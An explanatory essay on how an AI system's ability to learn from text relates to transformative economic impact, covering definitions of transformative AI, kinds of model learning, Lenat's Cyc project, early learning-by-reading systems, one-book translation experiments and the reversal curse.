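# How an AI system's ability to learn relates to its general capability and its economic impact

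## What it means for learning to be necessary or sufficient

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by adjusting it on examples rather than by writing out the steps, and today's leading AI systems all come from it. How much a system can learn, and from what, affects how many kinds of work it can do and how much it changes what an economy produces. Suppose a machine could learn any subject from books well enough to use it. This ability is sufficient to transform the economy if a machine that had it would do so whatever else was missing, and necessary if no machine without it could. Whether it is either depends on what "transform" means and on which of several processes "learning" refers to.

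### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which an AI meets if it fits any of three descriptions. The first is an AI that does, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. The second is an AI that can perform, unaided and for roughly what people cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. The third is a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the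 broad one, though neither strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote, also published a note stressing how large a change it has in mind, in contrast to looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, whose respondents agreed on little, used a version of Karnofsky's wages test without the condition on cost. It defined transformative AI as AI that can autonomously perform tasks that account for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for over half of total world wages. A system that does an accountant's work for $2,000 an hour could count towards the survey's test but not towards Karnofsky's, and few firms would pay for it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much stricter definition. Its "transformative AGI" has to perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less,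 which the paper puts at $25 an hour. It also has to be in use at scale, whereas Karnofsky's wages test concerns only what the systems can do.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposes three levels of transformative AI rather than a single threshold. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Narrowly transformative AI causes such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign of it. Radically transformative AI causes change extreme enough to alter the trends in long-run measures of human progress, and only this level is comparable to the industrial revolution.

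Whether an AI system needs to be able to learn from books depends on the level of transformation. A network of cameras that recognises faces could permanently change policing without being able to study anything, so a narrow transformation does not require this ability. The wages test looks harder to pass without it, because a system would need the knowledge used in thousands of occupations, and much of that knowledge is in print. However, developers might also train a separate system for each occupation.

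Automated research is an intermediate case. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky imagined AI that takes over all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argued that such AI would be transformative even if it fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In one route he described, systems acquire a generic ability to learn from textbooks through a great deal of trial and error, then learn the science about as efficiently as a person does. In another, separate systems for roles such as writing papers or criticising designs train on data from people who already do that work. Learning by reading is therefore a good shortcut in his account, but not a necessary one. It isn't sufficient either, because the system must still come up with new ideas.

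Expected dates also depend on the definition. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), collected forecasts for five scenarios, some close to general intelligence and some much narrower. The experts expected the narrower ones earliest and with the least uncertainty.

### The kinds of learning

An accountant starting at a new firm has already studied accounting. She reads the firm's manual on her first morning and learns how the firm works over the following months. A language model, the text-predicting program at the core of most current AI systems, can do something like each of these three kinds of learning, by quite different means.

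Her schooling corresponds to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model predicts a large body of text piece by piece, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to reduce the errors. A pretrained model starts with information about double-entry bookkeeping but none about the firm.

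Reading the manual corresponds to in-context learning. Someone puts the manual into the model's input along with the task, and the model follows the firm's rules, such as when to write off a bad debt. The model's weights don't change, so unlike an accountant who has read the manual, it retains nothing from it after the session ends.

A model doing a firm's accounts can learn how the firm works in two ways. The first is to keep notes, as an accountant might record that one client always pays late or that a partner wants provisions on a separate line. These notes, along with skill files and other records stored outside the weights, make up the model's persistent state. The software around the model, its harness, saves them and feeds the relevant ones into later sessions, where the model uses them through in-context learning. The second way is for developers to keep training the model on records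 of its work, which changes its weights after deployment. This is more like an accountant who, after a year, no longer looks anything up. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. For example, the model might master the firm's chart of accounts but get worse at tax law.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort deployed systems in much this way, by how long an adaptation lasts. In a frozen model there is none; in-context learning lasts until the session ends; external storage and altered weights both carry over to later sessions. They leave out new model releases and one-off retraining by a user, since neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of such learning, puts the matter compactly. Write $\theta$ for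 the weights, $s$ for the persistent state, $e$ for the experience available to learn from and $U$ for the rule that turns experience into changes. One step of learning is then

$$(\theta', s') = U(\theta, s, e).$$

When the weights are frozen, the update becomes $U(\theta, s, e) = (\theta, s')$, and only the notebook $s$ changes. In-context learning by itself changes neither $\theta$ nor $s$, so nothing learned that way persists after the context ends.

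*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, with every interaction starting fresh. This is still broadly right about the weights but too strong for whole products, since Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that commercial systems already carry memory from one session to the next.

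Whether such products "learn on the job" therefore depends partly on the definition. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (an LLM is a large language model) counts an agent as an effective continual learner to the extent that it constantly undergoes persistent updates in deployment, learns useful things from them efficiently, and keeps its existing abilities. A notebook's entries persist, and adding them doesn't change the model's weights. The dispute is mostly about efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each entry. Learning well within a very long input also qualifies under this definition, though as a weaker form of continual learning than lasting changes to the weights.

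An AI system can learn from the same accounting textbook in pretraining, from its input, from a page of saved notes, or through later training. "It can learn any subject from its books" is therefore several claims, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others. For example, a model that learned from thousands of accounting texts in pretraining may still misapply a standard revised last month when first given the new text.

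### Prerequisites and triggers

A prerequisite is a necessary condition, meaning that the effect does not occur without it. A trigger is sufficient for the effect when added to the conditions already in place. Because those conditions differ between settings, the same ability can cause a large change in one and no visible change in another.

Suppose automated accounting spreads through an economy once a system can learn accounting from books, can keep what it learns about each firm, and costs less than an accountant. Let each condition be necessary, and let the three together be sufficient. The effect then begins when the slowest of them arrives:

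$$T = \max(t_{\text{read}},\ t_{\text{keep}},\ t_{\text{cost}}).$$

The years below are invented.

| Order of arrival | Learns from books | Keeps what it learns | Costs less than an accountant | Effect begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost comes last | year 2 | year 5 | year 9 | year 9 |
| Reading comes last | year 9 | year 2 | year 5 | year 9 |
| Keeping comes last | year 5 | year 9 | year 2 | year 9 |

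Reading is equally necessary in every row. When low cost comes last, the reading machine appears in year 2 but has no effect for seven years, so an observer in year 6 might well conclude that reading never mattered. When reading comes last, the effect follows immediately, and the same observer would credit reading with all of it. A laboratory that developed reading a year earlier would change nothing in the first case. In the second, it would bring the whole effect forward, though no earlier than the date when all the other conditions were met. Calling learning the trigger therefore implies that every other condition has already been met.

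Real economies usually have more than one route to a result. Imagine that firms adopt one standard set of accounts, so that little remains to learn about each of them. The effect now begins when the quicker route is complete:

$$T = \min\big[\max(t_{\text{read}}, t_{\text{keep}}, t_{\text{cost}}),\ \max(t_{\text{read}}, t_{\text{standard}}, t_{\text{cost}})\big].$$

Reading is still a prerequisite because both routes include it, but keeping what the system learns no longer is, because one route does without it. Showing that some kind of learning is necessary requires ruling out every route that avoids it, which is much harder than showing that the learning would help.

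The limited historical evidence fits this picture. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has produced a radical transformation on its own. Such transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social factors. But they also thought that one critical technology, steam power in the case of the Industrial Revolution, had at least started the change. Both can be true if steam power triggered the change when other conditions were already in place. They add that AI may be unusual because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

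The current literature contains claims of both kinds. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems that would have to be solved for any plausible AGI, including learning from about as much experience as a human needs and acquiring new knowledge without destroying old knowledge. This is a claim about what is necessary for AGI. Karnofsky defined transformative AI to include systems that lack many human abilities, so the claim does not carry over to transformative AI without further argument. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) comes closer to claiming that learning is sufficient. It agrees that continual learning is a primary bottleneck on the way to AGI, and relays the argument that a model which truly learned online could pool what all its copies learn, so that one system would in effect learn every job. Even if the pooling works, it would transform an economy soon afterwards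 only if the system were also cheap and reliable enough and firms were ready to use it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probabilities of ten steps that must all succeed. They gave a 40% chance to "We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans", reasoning that many skills take people years of feedback and can't be learned from demonstrations alone. They gave 60% to suitable algorithms, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap robots, and 46% to enough chips and power. The other five steps concerned regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and depressions. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the product is 0.4%. On these estimates, faster learning is necessary but far from sufficient, because raising its probability from 40% to 100% while keeping the other figures the same would increase the product to only about 1%.

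Multiplying ten probabilities together almost always gives a small number, which is the obvious objection to this method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and name two errors that would make the method unfair: overlooking parallel routes, and using odds that ignore the success of earlier steps. They think they avoided both, partly because they described the steps generically. The weak point is probably how strongly the steps depend on one another. If machines that learn quickly also speed up chip design, then the 16% for running costs is too low once the learning step has succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate hardware, citing physical limits on energy efficiency. Someone who disagrees with them about this will get a very different total, even if they keep the 40% for the learning step. The figures are also three years old,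 and are more useful for showing how jointly necessary conditions behave than as current odds.

### The chain, and how to watch it

Several conditions must hold, roughly in sequence, for learning from text to change the economy, and each can fail even when the earlier ones are met. The system first has to learn from text and gain knowledge it can state. Practice then has to turn some of that knowledge into skill, so that a model that can recite the rule on bad debts can also apply it to a messy ledger. On the job, the system has to learn facts that nobody wrote down and retain what it learns after the session ends. What it learns in one job has to help it in others before it is broadly capable. Firms then have to adopt it and reorganize work around it, and the tasks it still cannot do must not limit total output.

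Forecasters track such a chain through milestones. A useful milestone comes before the effect, and people can check whether it has happened. "Half of all accountants have lost their jobs to AI" is easy to check but comes far too late, since it is the effect. "The system understands accounting" might come early, but no one could say exactly when it happened. A better milestone would be that a model, given a manual published after its training ended, completes new casework under that manual as well as a newly qualified accountant does. Casework is a better test than a written exam because people who pass the exam usually have the other abilities the job needs, while a machine may pass without them. The model would also have to succeed more than once, since a single success may be a fluke.

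Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* proposes a way to choose which AI milestones to watch. Experts list possible milestones and map which ones make others possible. Those that several others depend on serve as early warnings. Learning from books would qualify as one if many later abilities depend on it.

When interviewers asked AI researchers what would considerably change their views on automating AI research, the answers varied in how well they meet the two requirements. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that 22 transcripts discussed this question, with coding ability the most concrete near-term sign. One participant wanted 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Several cited the length of task that leading systems can complete, which the research nonprofit METR measures and which is about as easy to check as any sign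 of this kind. Others looked for a large productivity gain among AI researchers themselves, tenfold in one case, but the effect would be well under way by then. Two named companies starting to keep their best models in-house for a competitive edge. That might well be informative, but it would also make every other milestone harder for outsiders to check.

How much warning a milestone gives again depends on which other conditions are already met. If low cost is the last condition to be met, a successful reading test in year 2 comes seven years before the effect. If reading is last, the test succeeds in year 9, at the same time as the effect, and gives no warning. A forecaster who hears that a machine has learned a subject from its books therefore also needs to know what the machine costs to run at that time and how much it retains of what it learns at work.

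## The early expectation that a reading machine would teach itself

In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat expected that his system, Cyc, would be able to learn mostly from text by around the end of 1994. Until then, people would type common sense into it. His reasoning is still the best case for thinking that learning from books could be sufficient. A system gains knowledge by reading, and that knowledge helps it get more out of the next page, because writers leave out what they assume their readers already know. Once the system knows enough, it should keep learning without help from its builders, and learn faster as it goes.

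This loop could fail in two ways. Extra knowledge might improve reading only slightly, so that the system accumulates facts at a steady pace. Or the system might misread a page, store the error and use it to interpret the next page, so that its knowledge gets less reliable the more it reads.

### Why Lenat began with knowledge

Lenat began work on Cyc after two of his own programs had stopped learning. AM started from 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for developing them. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) blamed the limits of both programs on how little knowledge they started with. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the trees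 to spread.

The two authors generalized this into the knowledge principle, which states that a system does a difficult task well mainly because it has a lot of knowledge specific to that task. Part of their evidence was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the geometry of space allows 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms reduce these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum reduce them to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry rules out about 200,000 more, and rules for interpreting a second kind of spectrum leave only one. A fast enough computer could search all 43 million candidates, but a program that uses chemists' knowledge can skip almost all of that search.

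Dendral shows that knowledge helps a program solve problems, but not that it helps a program learn. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that it does, because learning is itself a task that needs knowledge. A program with little knowledge will therefore learn slowly, a trap they called Catch 22. They called the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming, but admitted that the evidence for the research programme they built on it was only moderate.

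The problem of needing knowledge in order to gain it seemed worst for reading. In "The box is in the pen" the pen is an enclosure, and in "The ink is in the pen" it is a writing instrument. The sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know roughly how big boxes are to tell which pen is meant. Lenat (1995) gave a similar pair in *CYC*. If the police arrest demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" are the police, but if "they advocated violence", "they" are the demonstrators. He argued that the facts needed to settle such questions are so obvious that hardly anyone publishes them, even in books for children. If so, a machine would need to get common sense some other way before it could read.

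Lenat's solution was to have people write down the obvious. Cyc's staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and recorded what each writer had taken for granted. From a passage about using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they would record that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, and then that the product of any commercial process is worth more than what goes into it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, expected the work to get easier as the collection grew, because copying a similar entry and changing a few details is quicker than writing a new one. A large collection would usually contain a similar entry, and the system could suggest some of the changes itself. If it had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it might propose an analogous rule for fighting a disease.

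### The forecast and what happened

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned for people to enter knowledge by hand until reading became the faster way to add more. Once the system reached the frontier of human knowledge, it would have to make its own discoveries. They allowed about a decade for the hand entry and another for the reading. The hand entry would cost $50 million, take 200 person-years and produce a little under a million "frames", or structured entries. One of the estimates behind the number of frames came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who reckoned that people form about four lasting memories an hour. That makes 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and age 21.

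The threshold in this plan was fairly modest. Reading only had to add knowledge faster than people could type it in, and the system did not have to change abruptly when that happened.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, was more specific. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he predicted, letting the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts would take less work than entering facts by hand. He jokingly gave the exact date as September 1, 1994, because that was ten years after the project began. He also reported that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, which was encouraging but did not show whether Cyc was any closer to reading.

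By November 1995 the date had passed. Lenat reported about a million hand-written axioms, wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point", and had very high hopes for the next ten years. The project had used only about 100 person-years, though, half of what the 1987 plan called for. It's hard to tell how far behind schedule it was, because Lenat had counted entries in 1989 and axioms in 1995. He thought the exact count didn't matter, because a general rule that people in one profession rarely belong to another replaces a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." That is sensible engineering, but it gave outsiders no way to check how close Cyc was to the transition point. A better milestone would have been the number of correct entries Cyc could add in an hour from an unfamiliar article, compared with a person doing the same job.

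Cyc never began to teach itself, and reading never replaced entering knowledge by hand. It eventually grew to roughly 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, ten times the labour and four times the money in the 1987 plan. Companies used it for jobs such as combining databases.

Some critics had thought from the start that the approach was mistaken. They saw an entry such as "water flows downhill" as only a label for something people understand using a great deal of hidden mental machinery. They argued that a system needs whatever generates such facts more than it needs a list of them. Cyc's defenders replied that lack of knowledge was the more likely reason for slow learning, because researchers had overrated clever machinery and kept starting new systems from almost nothing. They added that any project of this size would make some disputable choices,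 and that a better design could always import Cyc's entries. But few builders of other systems were eager to import them, as they should have been if a shortage of such knowledge was holding their systems back.

Cyc's record is evidence against the idea that enough hand-entered common sense will make a machine able to read. It does not refute the broader idea of the loop, because Cyc never read well enough to start one.

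### Machines that learned by reading, around 2007

*A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007) describes Learning Reader, a system built at Northwestern University that did use Cyc's knowledge. The researchers gave it 62 stories, 956 sentences in all, about the geography, history and current events of the Middle East. Beforehand, they split complicated sentences into simpler ones, cut the text into 186 snippets and gave each snippet a topic. The system then matched the words against stored phrase patterns. From three sentences about a bombing in Al Anbar, for example, it produced entries for the place, the date and the deaths of 14 soldiers.

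In a later stage, which the researchers called rumination, the system generated questions about what it had read, such as who was involved in an attack. It tried to answer them by deduction from what it already knew or by analogy with other cases. The researchers tested the effect of each stage with 871 automatically generated questions.

| What the system had done | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy of answers |
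|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 87 | 0 | 100% |
| Read the stories | 320 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Read, then made deductions | 434 | 3 | 99.3% |
| Read, made deductions and accepted analogies | 525 | 48 | 90.8% |

Reading more than tripled the number of answers and introduced only one error, and deduction added over a hundred more answers. Analogy added about 90, but half were wrong, which is a problem for Lenat's plan because he relied on analogy to connect new facts with old ones. The system also misread some sentences, and in one run it recorded the Sudan as a military person. Forbus and colleagues left it to future experiments to determine whether repeated reading and rumination would reduce or amplify such errors.

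The quiz tested whether reading adds knowledge, but not whether that knowledge improves later reading, which is the other half of the loop. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare how well the system read the last few stories with and without having read the earlier ones. The closest they came was raising the number of phrase patterns from about 1,000 to 28,000, which increased the number of sentences that yielded at least one entry from 6.6 to 7.2 per text, out of an average of 15.4. This comparison probably understates the benefit of more patterns, because the researchers had chosen the first 1,000 to suit these stories. Even with the larger set, the system got nothing from more than half of the sentences, although they were all in simplified English.

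Forbus, Lockwood and colleagues wrote in *Steps Towards a 2nd Generation Learning by Reading System* (2009) that Learning Reader would have been impossible without Cyc's knowledge, which is some support for Lenat. But they also found gaps in that knowledge while working on a successor to Learning Reader. A Navy training manual said that a wedge is a special kind of inclined plane, and mentioned that Abraham Lincoln split logs with one. The knowledge base had entries for only two kinds of wedge, a golf club and a sandwich. To learn anything from the manual, the system first had to detect that neither was the kind the manual meant.

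*Learning by Reading* (Barker, Agashe and colleagues, 2007) pursued the more ambitious goal of a system that reads unrestricted text on a topic and builds a model it can reason with. The Knowledge Systems Group at UT-Austin built the prototype with language researchers at the Information Sciences Institute. The group explained on its project page that understanding sentences would supply new facts, and a well-organized store of facts would help the system interpret ambiguous sentences. A system might therefore start with general knowledge and a pile of texts and "bootstrap itself to a state of domain expertise".

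Their prototype began with about 700 general concepts, such as barrier and container, and read paragraphs about the human heart written at roughly the level of Wikipedia. The group had to add ten more concepts by hand, including pump and muscle, before starting. They then compared the prototype's output with human readers' output to set a baseline for later systems. This pilot on a single organ could show that the parts worked together, but it was much too small to show whether the loop would keep going.

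### How far reading could take a machine

None of these systems read well, so they left open what would happen if one did. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered a machine that already reasons about as well as a person, and asked how long it would take to become vastly more capable than all of humanity. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

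Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, so he expected the change to be explosive if it came. One of his reasons was the possibility of a content overhang. People have already written down an enormous amount, and a machine that could read and understand it at computer speed might become much more capable without anyone having to improve its design.

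*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a page from an online reading group on the book, contains the reply that this overhang has probably gone already and is a one-off event in any case. The reply is stronger than it may look, because the size of any jump depends on when machines can first use the library. If only a machine of human ability can use it, the whole gain arrives at once, on top of that ability. But if much weaker machines can use it, they get most of the gain as they improve, leaving little for a sudden jump later.

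None of these researchers wrote the reading loop as an equation, but a standard growth curve with invented numbers can illustrate it. Let $K$ be what the system knows, $N$ what the library holds, and $s$ the speed at which existing knowledge produces more knowledge through reading. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sK\left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right).$$

The $K$ outside the bracket represents the loop, since a system that knows twice as much learns twice as fast. The bracket is the share of the library that the system hasn't learned yet. If $s$ is 2 per year and the system starts with 1% of $N$, it reaches 10% after about 1.2 years and 90% after about 3.4, and then levels off.

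Lenat's threshold depends on how the rate of learning by reading compares with the rate of typing. If people can enter 1% of the library a year by hand, reading overtakes them once the system knows about 0.5% of it. If $s$ is 0.02 instead, reading never overtakes typing, because it adds at most 0.5% a year, when the system knows half of the library. Starting from 1%, the system would need about 340 years of reading to reach 90%. Whether the threshold exists therefore depends on $s$, which nobody had measured when Lenat made his forecasts. The equation also leaves out errors, which could lower $s$ as the system reads more.

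However large $s$ is, growth stops at $N$. A system can get slightly past this limit by deducing things from what it has read, as Learning Reader did. But many questions can't be answered from any combination of books. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, and its results determine which experiments are worth doing next. Once a system has learned what it can from books, further growth depends on discovery, which faster reading does little to speed up.

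### What language models changed

Lenat had planned for common sense first and reading second. Language models acquired both together by learning to predict text, and nobody had to enter common sense by hand. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed a big enough neural network among the things that AI researchers wish would work. In 1995 Lenat denied that statistics about which words occur together could settle sentences like the ones about the pen and the police. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, so he and Feigenbaum were wrong about neural networks. Few writers state that a pen for animals is bigger than a box, but a model can learn it from many passages that imply it.

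Machines were also able to use ordinary prose before they could use Cyc's tidy entries, the reverse of what had seemed reasonable to expect. They therefore did not need hand-entered common sense to learn from text. Lenat's more general claim, that competence takes a very large amount of knowledge, has held up much better than his method of supplying it.

He also predicted that a system able to learn from text would go on to teach itself. Something like this does happen during pretraining, because what a model has learned from earlier text helps it predict later text. But people chose the texts, paid for the computers and decided when to stop. After that the weights stayed fixed, even though the models had read far more than any person could in a lifetime. To improve them further, developers used larger training runs and added other kinds of training, including practice on tasks with feedback.

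## What language models gain from reading

People tend to use "learned" for four different results when a language model takes in a text, whether through training or through its input. If the text is a new standard for lease accounting, the model might recite it, answer questions about it, apply it to a contract unlike any it has seen, or keep a firm's books under it for three months. There is good evidence that models can do the first two. They sometimes manage the third, but in the hardest tests they fail far more often than they succeed. Hardly any experiments isolate the fourth.

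### Two ways of taking in a text

When developers train a model on a text, the procedure scores its prediction of each token (a word or part of a word) with

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gave it. $L$ is large when the model found the actual text unlikely. Each adjustment to lower it has to be small, because the same weights also hold everything else the model knows, and a big correction for one sentence would damage the rest. A single reading therefore changes the model's predictions very little. Whether a model can later recall a fact depends largely on how common the fact is in the training data, as Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, point out.

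Training costs a lot up front, but afterwards the model can use what it has learned in any session without seeing the text again. But it may never learn a rare fact, or may recall it only in reply to certain questions, and later training can overwrite it.

A language model computes each new token from everything before it, including any text in the input. It can therefore quote a figure it has seen only once. But the harness has to supply the text again in each new session, and the computer has to reprocess it or load saved results from the earlier processing. The model may also overlook the relevant page, or find it and misapply it.

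### A language from one grammar book

The best-known test of learning from a single book uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts but a thorough reference grammar. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models that grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations, and asked them to translate new sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that a person who didn't speak Kalamang attempted the same task with the same materials.

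The measure, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives the early scores. Tanzer and colleagues scored 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, using shortcuts to fit the material into the models' limited input. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that could take in the whole book, scored 59.1, above the human score.

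The model could have done well without learning from the book's explanations of grammar, because the book also contains over 1,000 example sentences with translations, and the model could have matched new sentences to those. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested this by separating the examples from the explanations and giving each part to a cheaper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The study used 100 test sentences and scored the translations with chrF++, a variant that takes word order into account, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

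| What the model had in its input | Tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same example sentences, tidied up, with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

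The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they worked as well on their own as the whole book did. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book gave scores 3.6 points higher, but this gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly.

The explanations alone roughly doubled the score that the model got with no material, probably because prose about a language mentions many of its words. Aycock and colleagues could predict the score for each kind of input from the share of the test's vocabulary that the input contained, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond that. They also trained a small translation model on the example sentences for about an hour. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 translating into English. For Guarani, a language Gemini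 already knew a little, adding a whole grammar lowered the score for translating into the language from 26.6 to 22.2.

Aycock and colleagues then tried tasks for which grammar should matter more. In one, the model labeled each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. It got 21.0% right from the explanations alone, 40.1% from the whole book and 45.4% from the examples. Adding a list of the language's features, such as its word order rules, to the examples raised accuracy to 46.1%. The same list improved the model's ability to tell real sentences from scrambled ones by up to three points. The researchers concluded that models can use grammar when it comes in the right form and the task calls for it. They may be right, but the gains from the list are small for tests of about 100 sentences, and the examples helped much more in both tasks.

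The original comparison with a person has weaknesses too. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person may have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences. The grammar is also meant for linguists rather than learners. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, which adapted the method to another language, Kanuri, criticizes the discussion for paying little attention to the kind of translation involved or to how people judge the output.

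Both Kalamang experiments used models that developers have long since replaced. Later work supports the main finding but qualifies it. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Marmonier and colleagues in which models learned something about invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Training the models on worked reasoning helped a great deal, though less with complex constructions. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites findings that models struggle to locate the rule a sentence needs and to apply complicated rules, which would explain the failures.

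If practice helps, then using a reference book is partly a skill that developers can train, separate from knowing what the book says. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve how the model uses the dictionaries, grammar notes and examples in its input.

### Writing a few documents into the weights

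Developers can train a model on a text so that the benefit of reading it lasts, but training on a small text teaches the model surprisingly little that it can use.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can fail to recall a fact when the order in which they learned it is reversed. The researchers trained models on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that the models couldn't have learned the pairings in pretraining. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others the description always came first. The models failed when tested in the opposite order. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the result, a model that had learned "A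 is B" and then saw "B is" was no more likely to continue with A than with a random word.

The way training works explains much of this. A sentence that puts the name $A$ before the description $B$ raises $p_\theta(B \mid A)$, the probability of the description given the name. By the rules of probability, the reverse should follow from it:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

But a language model doesn't derive one of these quantities from the other. It computes each directly from its weights, and training on the sentence adjusts those weights to improve only the prediction the sentence requires. Models can usually answer in both directions when the sentence is in the input, so the failure comes from how training stores the fact rather than from an inability to recognize that the two statements are equivalent.

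Changing the training method can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversed task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that using more text doesn't solve the problem, because even a collection the size of the internet mentions most facts only rarely. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

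A question can differ in more than word order from the sentence a model learned the fact from. It may use other terms or depend on a second fact from another chapter, and each variation requires a somewhat different prediction, so a fact usually has to appear in many forms before a model can use it freely. Common facts already do, because thousands of people have written about them in their own words, but the facts in a firm's internal manual do not.

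*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to produce that variety artificially. The researchers started with 1.3 million tokens of text that came with comprehension questions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the work again, reports that the benefit of repeated rephrasing, the obvious method, fell off quickly. A procedure called EntiGraph worked better. In it, GPT-4 picks out the people, places and ideas in a text and writes new passages about how they relate. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the original.

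The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on these passages and then tested it on the questions without giving it the texts. If $n$ is the number of synthetic tokens, accuracy rose roughly as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log n,$$

so each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points, at twice the cost of the doubling before. At 455 million tokens, the model had made 80% of the gain that it would have made from having the source documents available. Some of the credit belongs to GPT-4, though. It had the texts in its input as it wrote, so it had already worked out many of the connections that the smaller model went on to memorize.

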